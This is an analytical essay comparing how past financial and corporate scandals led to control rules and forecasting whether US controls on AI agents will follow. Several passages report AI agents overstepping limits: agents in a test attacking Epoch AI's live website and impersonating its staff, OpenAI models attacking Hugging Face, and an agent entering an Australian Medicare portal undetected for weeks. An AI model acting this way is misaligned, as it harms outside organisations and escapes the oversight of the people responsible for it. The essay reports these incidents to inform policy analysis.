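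Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, found that Dodd-Frank had eroded unusually fast. Regulators never adopted the rules it called for on bankers' bonuses. Congress raised the asset threshold for the strictest bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which this change exempted from some requirements, failed in 2023. By contrast, the securities laws of the 1930s lasted about half a century without major cuts. Coffee suggests that the crash of 1929 had more vivid villains, whose conduct matched the reforms more closely. Limits on lending are also hard to defend, because borrowers like easy credit as much as banks do.

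Critics of crisis laws argue nearly the opposite, that bad American rules are hard to remove because Congress seldom agrees to repeal anything. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives both sides some support. It is still law after 24 years, but the SEC's 2026 proposal would exempt most of the companies that still need an auditor's opinion on their financial controls. Coffee accepts that the original requirement was too costly for small companies, so part of the loosening was a correction.

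Whether a control survives seems to depend largely on its cost. Opponents of a cheap control have little to gain from waiting for the public to forget the scandal. Auditors still attend stock counts and write to customers 87 years after McKesson, and no lobby campaigns against it. Management's own report on controls has also lasted much better than the auditor's opinion on them, which is expensive.

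Reformers can also prepare for efforts to weaken their laws. Alastair Mactaggart, the property developer behind California's privacy law, saw technology companies begin to weaken it as soon as it passed. In 2020 he put a second measure to the voters, which lawmakers can strengthen but not weaken, and it won about 56 percent of the vote. Culpepper says Amazon then wrote a much milder privacy law for Virginia, which a legislator introduced. The companies hoped that a large group of lenient states would keep California's law from becoming the national standard.

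Coffee found that the European Union both adopts reforms and retreats from them more slowly than the United States, because no single party or leader controls Brussels. This doesn't apply to Britain, where a government with a majority can usually pass or drop what it likes. After Carillion, the British government retreated from reform before it had passed a law.

### The cases side by side

The table lists these cases with the earlier ones, roughly in order of how quickly the rule followed. Months are counted from the event that made the failure public to the adoption of the rule, unless the cell gives another start or end point. The other columns are judgments, and readers could reasonably disagree with some of them.

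| Case and reform | Ready-made proposal | Identifiable victims | Repeated shocks | Clear missing control | Body able to act | Organised opposition | Months to reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKesson & Robbins: audit checks, 1939 | Yes | Few | No | Yes | Yes | Weak | 5 |
| Bank failures: control reports, 1991 | Yes | Taxpayers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | 8 from GAO's review |
| Enron and WorldCom: Sarbanes-Oxley, 2002 | Yes | Staff, investors | Yes | Partly | Yes | Strong, then collapsed | 8 |
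| Elixir Sulfanilamide: drug law, 1938 | Mostly | 105 dead | No | Yes | Yes | Strong | About 9 |
| Snowden: EU data protection law | Yes | Few | No | Partly | Yes | Strong | 9 to Parliament's vote |
| Trading errors: market access rule, 2010 | Yes | Few | Yes, small | Yes | Yes | Weak | 10 from the proposal |
| Wirecard: German law, 2021 | Partly | Investors | No | Yes | Yes | Weak | 11 |
| Financial crisis: Dodd-Frank, 2010 | Yes | Many | Yes | Partly | Yes | Strong but divided | 22; under 3 from the hearing |
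| Knight and other market faults: Regulation SCI, 2014 | Yes | Few | Yes | Partly | Yes | Some | 27 |
| Foreign bribery: control rules, 1977 | Yes | Few | Yes | Partly | Yes | Some | About 50 |
| Carillion: governance code | Yes | Pensioners, suppliers | Some | Yes | Weakly | Strong | 96 to taking effect; no law |
| Interstate Hosiery: supervision standard, 1948 | No | Few | No | Vague | Yes | Weak | About 120 |
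| Equity Funding: computer auditing | Partly | Investors | No | Disputed | Yes | Some | No rule traced to it |
| Frauds of the 1980s: control reports for listed companies | Yes | Investors | Yes | Partly | Yes | Strong | No rule |
| FTX: federal crypto law | Yes | Customers | Some | Yes | Divided | Strong | No rule |
| ExxonMobil: US climate policy | Yes | Few | No | No | Divided | Strong | No rule |

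A ready-made proposal looks close to necessary for quick reform. Every reform that took less than a year had at least part of one. But there were also proposals in the cases of Carillion, FTX and the frauds of the 1980s, so having one isn't enough to get a law passed.

Identifiable victims matter less than most people would expect. Carillion's pensioners and FTX's customers were easy to identify, but no law followed. McKesson led to reform even though its victims were mostly shareholders whom few people could have named. This agrees with Lee's experimental result. Repeated shocks helped end the opposition to Sarbanes-Oxley, but the frauds of the 1980s were also repeated and the SEC's proposal still failed.

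A clear missing control helps a little more, because it tells lawmakers what to require. Interstate's remedy was vague and took ten years.

The best dividing line is whether a body with the power to decide already had the matter before it or faced a deadline, though the columns only partly capture this. The drug bill, the European data law, Dodd-Frank and the Senate's version of Sarbanes-Oxley were all in a legislature when the decisive shock came. The SEC had already proposed its market access rule. Congress had to deal with the empty deposit insurance fund in 1991, and German ministers had an election coming. The accountants of 1939 needed no bill and could quickly change their own standards, with the SEC watching.

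In Britain, by contrast, ministers began commissioning reviews after Carillion collapsed, and by the time they had a plan the anger had gone. FTX fits the pattern less well because the Senate already had a bill, though the bill's best-known supporter was the man accused of the fraud.

Strong opposition therefore doesn't rule out reform if a scandal breaks when opponents have to vote. Opposition can also fail because it is divided. The *Dodd-Frank* study published by the University of Sheffield attributes the creation of the new consumer protection bureau partly to disagreements within the financial industry, which made the campaign against the bureau ineffective.

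However, bills reach a legislature because they already have supporters, and some of these reforms would eventually have passed without a scandal, though in weaker form. The scandals may only have brought them forward by a year or two and made them somewhat stronger.

### The trouble with famous cases

Twelve of the sixteen cases in the table, or 75 percent, led to some kind of reform, which is far higher than the share for scandals in general. Hail and colleagues counted 230 scandals and 48 regulations in the United States between 1851 and 2015. If each regulation was a response to a different scandal, only 21 percent of the scandals led to one. The true share could be higher, because a single law can be a response to several scandals, as Sarbanes-Oxley was, or lower, because some of the 48 regulations surely had nothing to do with a scandal.

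Hindsight also makes the successful cases look tidier than they were. People who study a law look for earlier versions of it and usually find a ready-made proposal, but nobody looks as hard for the drafts that a forgotten scandal failed to revive. In May 2002, the Senate bill behind the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was stuck in committee and faced strong opposition, and an observer might well have predicted that the weaker House version would become law.

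*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), a law review essay, goes further and calls it "nearly impossible" to predict which events will trigger a financial law. Its list of past triggers includes close elections, a bank merger and a pandemic. The features in the table may therefore be more useful for ruling reforms out than for predicting them. A scandal is unlikely to lead to a reform if no proposal exists and no decision is pending, but even a scandal with every feature may not produce one.

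### Does the law just copy private practice?

A table that begins with scandals leaves out controls that spread without one. The consultant Mark Neely thinks controls usually spread this way, with markets building the safety record first and regulation then codifying what works. In *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Neely (2026) points to Lloyd's Register, which inspected and classified ships for insurers decades before governments regulated shipping. Fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical devices, and federal workplace rules later adopted private standards of this kind.

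This account of where rules come from holds up well. Company audits, attendance at stock counts, the control objectives of 1977 and the COSO framework all started in private practice. Hail and colleagues note that much early accounting regulation consisted of voluntary agreements and self-regulation.

Private practice supplied much of the content of the reforms, but it took public pressure to reach the firms that had ignored it. Hardly any company that is exempt from getting an auditor's opinion on its controls buys one anyway, and the maker of Elixir Sulfanilamide sold it without testing whether it was poisonous. Lloyd's Register had long advised on how deeply a ship could safely be loaded, but some owners kept sending overloaded ships to sea. Parliament made load lines compulsory in 1876, after a public campaign by the MP Samuel Plimsoll.

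Neely's evidence from AI is two reports from the autumn of 2026. Trajectory Labs, which evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents attacked the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, looking for answers that didn't exist, and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published accounts, though no law required it, and Epoch proposed that the whole testing industry adopt minimum standards of consent before a test, monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.

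Neely concedes that two reports are little evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect, but argues that they stayed honest because each knew the other would publish. That incentive depends on the victim knowing about the attack. A sunken ship was hard for insurers to miss, but Services Australia learned that an agent had entered its Medicare portal only when OpenAI emailed it twelve weeks later.

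## Forecasting controls on AI agents

Nobody can score the question "Will controls on AI agents arrive only after a scandal?" as written, because two people looking back from the end of 2028 could disagree about whether controls had arrived. A forecast needs a date and a test that an outsider can apply. The four questions below cover the main ways a control can reach a company: its own choice, a professional standard, a statute and a penalty.

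| Question | What would count as yes | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Do most large organisations that use agents limit and log them by the end of 2027? | A survey by someone who doesn't sell AI controls, in which more than half show enforced limits and logs that identify each agent | In one vendor's survey, 33 percent enforced minimum access |
| Does an audit standard for agents exist by the end of 2027? | A recognised standards body has published final criteria that outside auditors can use to give an opinion | Private criteria exist; the companies in the White House accord have promised common standards |
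| Does a US federal statute require outside audits of AI companies' controls by the end of 2028? | A signed law that binds at least some companies | Drafts only |
| Has a regulator fined a company over an agent's acts by the end of 2028? | A published decision that imposes a penalty and cites what the agent did | The European Commission was reportedly preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic |

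Small changes in a question's wording can reverse its answer. If a private firm's criteria count as an audit standard, one already exists, because AIUC publishes AIUC-1 and assessors test companies against it. If any automated program counts as an agent, the answer to the question about fines has been yes since 2013, when the SEC penalised Knight Capital. Managers also tend to overrate their own controls, so a survey that asks only for their opinion could produce a yes years too early.

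### What forecasters expected from Congress

Traders on Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on events, can buy a contract that pays $1 if a bill regulating AI becomes law by 1 January 2027, so a price of 17 cents implies a chance of about 17 percent. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* shows an implied chance of 32 percent in mid-March 2026, and ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* shows 17 percent in early June.

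To count under the contract's rules, a bill must forbid the creation of products that use large language models, limit how developers train them, prevent certain uses or restrict trade in them with foreigners. The rules give "performing actions on the web" as an example of a use, so a ban on some agents would count. A law that only required outside audits apparently would not, though it would be the closest AI equivalent of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

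Polymarket, a rival exchange, has a contract with very similar wording. CoinRithm's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* shows it at 35 percent around 11 June, about a week after Kalshi's was at 17. If the rules were identical, a trader could have bought "yes" on Kalshi for 17 cents and "no" on Polymarket for about 65, spending 82 cents for a guaranteed dollar. The gap probably lasted because so little money was being traded, with $14 exchanged on Polymarket in the previous day and $31 on Kalshi. Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* lists 597 traders and about $96,000 in total trading on the Polymarket contract, which is still small for a question about Congress.

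These prices all predate the breakouts. Metaculus, a site where people make predictions without betting money, has a slightly later forecast. On 26 July, five days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, 820 forecasters there gave a 21 percent chance of yes on the question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which covers 2026. President Trump had signed his executive order on AI models in June, but the question was still open, and the site listed the "watered down" order as a reason for a lower probability.

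Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* describes a similar dispute about what counts. The previous year's contract stood at 1 cent in December 2025, although Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act that May. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. It did not count because it does not regulate language models.

None of these contracts and questions runs past the start of 2027 or covers audits. They are more useful for showing that wording matters than for making an estimate for 2028.

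### Forecasts of a serious accident

Forecasters have also estimated the chance of a larger failure, which could change the outlook for a law. Manifold, where people bet play money, has a market called *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*. The AI's own decisions or output must cause the damage, and each death counts as $10 million, so 100 deaths are enough. In October 2025 traders put the chance at 25 percent by the end of 2026, 45 percent by the end of 2027 and 54 percent by the end of 2028.

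In January 2025, 136 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* roughly agreed, giving an 80 percent chance of an event that caused at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Both forecasts are old. The breakouts came nowhere near either threshold, but they showed that agents can get into places where they could cause that much harm.

Another Manifold market, *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, would resolve yes only if a single event made more than two major AI developers turn sharply towards work on alignment. Traders gave this a 16 percent chance in April 2025. The Hugging Face attack came close to meeting the condition, since OpenAI and Anthropic both changed course, but it is hard to name a third company that did so as sharply.

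Forecasting the number of incidents is less useful, because projections can range so widely that almost any outcome would fit. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) uses the OECD's incident monitor, whose monthly count rose from about 20 in 2018 to a peak of 844 in early 2024. It projects more than 2,500 incidents a month by 2030 in the worst case, about 1,000 in the middle case and fewer than in 2024 in the best case.

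*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why incident counts mislead. A rising count can mean that the systems have become more dangerous, that more people are using them or that reporters have become more interested. California makes driverless car companies report collisions and publishes the miles driven, so researchers can work out a rate, but agents have no equivalent of miles. Even for the cars, reports reached the public database an average of 170 days after the event, so a count for 2027 would still be incomplete in the middle of 2028.

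Software can now do some of this forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is less clear how well they handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. Whether Congress would act after a larger AI failure is also a conditional question.

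### Did the breakouts change public opinion?

Public opinion of AI seems to have changed only slightly. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39 percent of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest share since pollsters first asked the question in March (Lange 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The margin of error was three points, so the rise could be chance.

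Polls from before and after the breakouts show even less movement. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found at the end of September that 53 percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, "little changed" from March. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous agents.

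Support for rules is very high, but without earlier figures nobody can tell whether the summer's events caused it. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

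Whether opinion is partisan depends on the question. A partisan gap has opened in concern about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent.

The parties also differ on regulation, but majorities of both want stricter AI rules. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from early October, 80 percent of Democratic voters and 61 percent of Republicans supported them, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report. A third of Republicans also thought Trump's administration was not taking the risks seriously enough.

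Competition with China could weaken this agreement. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a Politico poll in which 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether to slow down if it meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. In Lange's poll, by contrast, 73 percent thought developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead, and 23 percent thought the opposite. The results probably differ because Politico's respondents had to consider losing the lead in exchange for safety.

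Neither party had a clear advantage on AI that autumn. Within a single month, the New York Times and Siena gave Republicans a small lead on the issue (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*), while Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead by 42 percent to 29. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also put Democrats ahead. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that few people thought either party had an advantage.

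This is fairly close to the conditions under which Culpepper and Lee expect a scandal to matter, because many voters have not yet learned what their party thinks. But members of both parties were more likely to support than oppose new cryptocurrency rules after FTX collapsed, and no law followed for years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Reuters that AI was not the top concern of most Americans. Politicians can ignore a policy that 80 percent of people support if few supporters base their vote on it.

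### A worked example: a federal audit law by the end of 2028

This example shows how a forecaster could use the history to estimate the probability that a federal statute requiring outside audits of AI companies' controls will be signed by 31 December 2028, just over 29 months after Hugging Face announced its break-in. The numbers are illustrative, and readers can change any input they disagree with.

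Thirteen of the sixteen cases compared earlier were American, and five of them led to a federal statute. The delays were 8 months each for the 1991 bank law and Sarbanes-Oxley, 9 for the 1938 drug law, 22 for Dodd-Frank and about 50 for the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. Four of the thirteen, or 31 percent, produced a statute within 29 months.

With only thirteen cases, reclassifying one changes the share by almost eight points. The 1991 bank law took eight months counting from GAO's review of failed banks, but more than five years counting from the start of the savings and loan failures in 1986. Using the earlier date lowers the share to 23 percent. The cases are also famous, and Hail and colleagues' broader count for the United States gave a rough share of only 21 percent, even with no limit on the delay.

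The lack of a statute so far is only weak evidence that none will pass. Each of the five laws came more than five months after its scandal. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) had already judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections was essentially gone.

Some features of 2026 make a law more likely. Draft bills exist, several incidents happened within a few months, and the missing controls are easy to describe. These features justify raising the forecast only slightly, because most of the thirteen cases also had a draft. Companies might also accept audits in return for a single national rule that replaces state laws, which the House draft of June offered. Congress passed its first major cryptocurrency law only after the industry wanted one.

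The president is the main obstacle to a new law. Presidents signed all five of the earlier laws, but Trump prefers self-policing, and his term lasts until 20 January 2029, after the deadline. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. The accord also gives lawmakers a reason to wait.

The forecast can be split by whether a much larger AI failure happens early enough for a law to follow. Manifold's prices imply that, if 2026 ends without a $1 billion incident, the chance of one by the end of 2028 is 39 percent, since (54 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25) = 0.39. A failure in late 2028 would leave no time for a law, so the example lowers this to one in three.

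- **With a larger failure:** the chance of an audit law is 30 percent, close to the share for the famous cases, on the view that the draft bills and the president's opposition roughly cancel out.
- **Without one:** the chance is 10 percent, about half the figure from the broader count, because the president and the accord would both be working against a bill with less public anger behind it.

The total is (1/3 × 30) + (2/3 × 10), or about 17 percent.

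A pessimist about legislation might put the chance of a larger failure at 20 percent, the chance of a law after one at 20 percent, and the chance of a law without one at 5 percent, which gives an 8 percent chance of a law overall. An optimist might use 50, 45 and 15 percent, which gives 30 percent. A fair range is therefore 8 to 30 percent, which doesn't account for the possibility that the whole method is wrong.

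With the other assumptions unchanged, suppose the president decides to sign an audit law, perhaps because the companies ask him to. If this raises the chance of a federal law to 50 percent with a larger failure and 30 percent without one, the total chance rises to 37 percent. If he stays opposed, the total rises only to 30 percent even when a larger failure is certain. With these inputs, the president's support raises the chance of a federal audit law more than a larger failure does, although such a failure might be what changes his mind.

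The same method would give a higher figure for a law that only required companies to report incidents, because reporting costs less than an audit and the costly parts of past reforms met the most resistance.

### Where the accounting comparison may fail

The estimate relies on AI scandals working roughly like financial ones, and there are several reasons to doubt this.

AI agents act much faster than accounting controls do, so the automatic limits that brokers must apply to their orders are a better precedent than a yearly audit. Audits would still be useful for checking the limits, because these can fail, as Knight Capital's did.

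Harm from agents also crosses borders more easily than harm from bank failures. Congress wrote the rule after American taxpayers paid for the failure of an insured American bank. When OpenAI's agent entered an Australian portal, Australia had the strongest reason to act, but OpenAI is based in the United States. Countries can still regulate foreign companies by setting conditions for selling in their markets, as the EU does with its AI Act. A developer that monitors its training runs to comply with EU rules would probably not build a separate, unmonitored process for everyone else, so Americans might get some of the benefit even if Congress does nothing.

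Accounting rules apply to thousands of companies, while six AI developers signed the White House accord. A regulator could inspect six companies more easily and could keep staff at each one. But researchers learned what Section 404 did by comparing many similar companies above and below a size threshold, and six very different developers can't be compared that way. Rules for a few developers also don't cover the models that anyone can download, which will keep getting more capable.

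AI capabilities change every year, so detailed rules are risky. Watching a stock count works about as well now as it did in 1939, but a law that names a particular kind of monitor could soon be out of date. Lawmakers usually write the aim into law and leave the method to others. The four control objectives of 1977, written this way, have lasted almost half a century. But such broad language lets companies judge themselves generously, which is an argument for having outsiders test the controls.

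The most serious doubt is that the first large failure may be one nobody can repair. After every scandal in this history, there was still a legislature to pass a law and a public to demand it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Lange. If that is even roughly right, a system that improves its rules after each disaster could fail because a disaster might leave nobody to improve them. The odds of this can't be estimated from the historical record, which contains only disasters that humanity survived.

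One reply is that small failures usually come first, and the breakouts could prompt a rule just as small trading errors prompted the market access rule. This works only if someone notices the small failures, and the Medicare intrusion went unnoticed for weeks. More capable agents may be better at hiding what they do.

Another reply is that rules for imagined disasters can be expensive and wrong. That is a good argument against fixing detailed technical methods in law, but a much weaker one against cheap precautions such as keeping test environments off the internet, saving logs where an agent can't alter them and telling victims promptly. These would be worth having even if no disaster ever happens.

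### What to watch in 2027

| Event | Would raise the 17 percent | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| The new Congress meets in January, and bills left over from the old one lapse | A committee approves an audit bill with votes from both parties | Hearings, but no committee vote by the end of the year |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of the year | Companies ask Congress for one national rule instead | Companies find the state laws easy to live with |
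| Auditors start work under the White House accord | An auditor finds serious faults and the public learns of them | Lawmakers cite clean reports as proof that the accord works |
| The European Commission decides whether to pursue OpenAI and Anthropic | It requires outside testing, so the companies bear the cost anyway | It accepts that the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests |

The committee vote would be the most informative of these, because many of the fast reforms were already moving through a legislature when the decisive shock came. If a bipartisan audit bill clears a committee in 2027, adding ten points to both chances of a law in the worked example would be reasonable, and would raise the total to 27 percent. If the year ends with neither a vote nor a larger failure, less time remains for either. Cutting the chance of a timely failure to 20 percent, and the chance of a law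 to 20 percent after such a failure and 4 percent without one, lowers the total to about 7 percent.

The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections makes a committee vote more likely, but it does not change who signs the bill.

Reports under the state laws are harder to interpret, because the laws' definitions would probably have excluded the summer's breakouts. If New York receives no reports in the first six months of its law, agents may have behaved well, companies may have failed to notice incidents, or lawyers may have decided the incidents did not qualify. A forecaster should leave the estimate unchanged until somebody checks the companies' logs.

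A European fine would immediately settle the fourth question in the first table, whatever Congress does. Australia may also legislate in 2027, and its law could be the first to cite a particular AI agent's intrusion as a reason for a rule.
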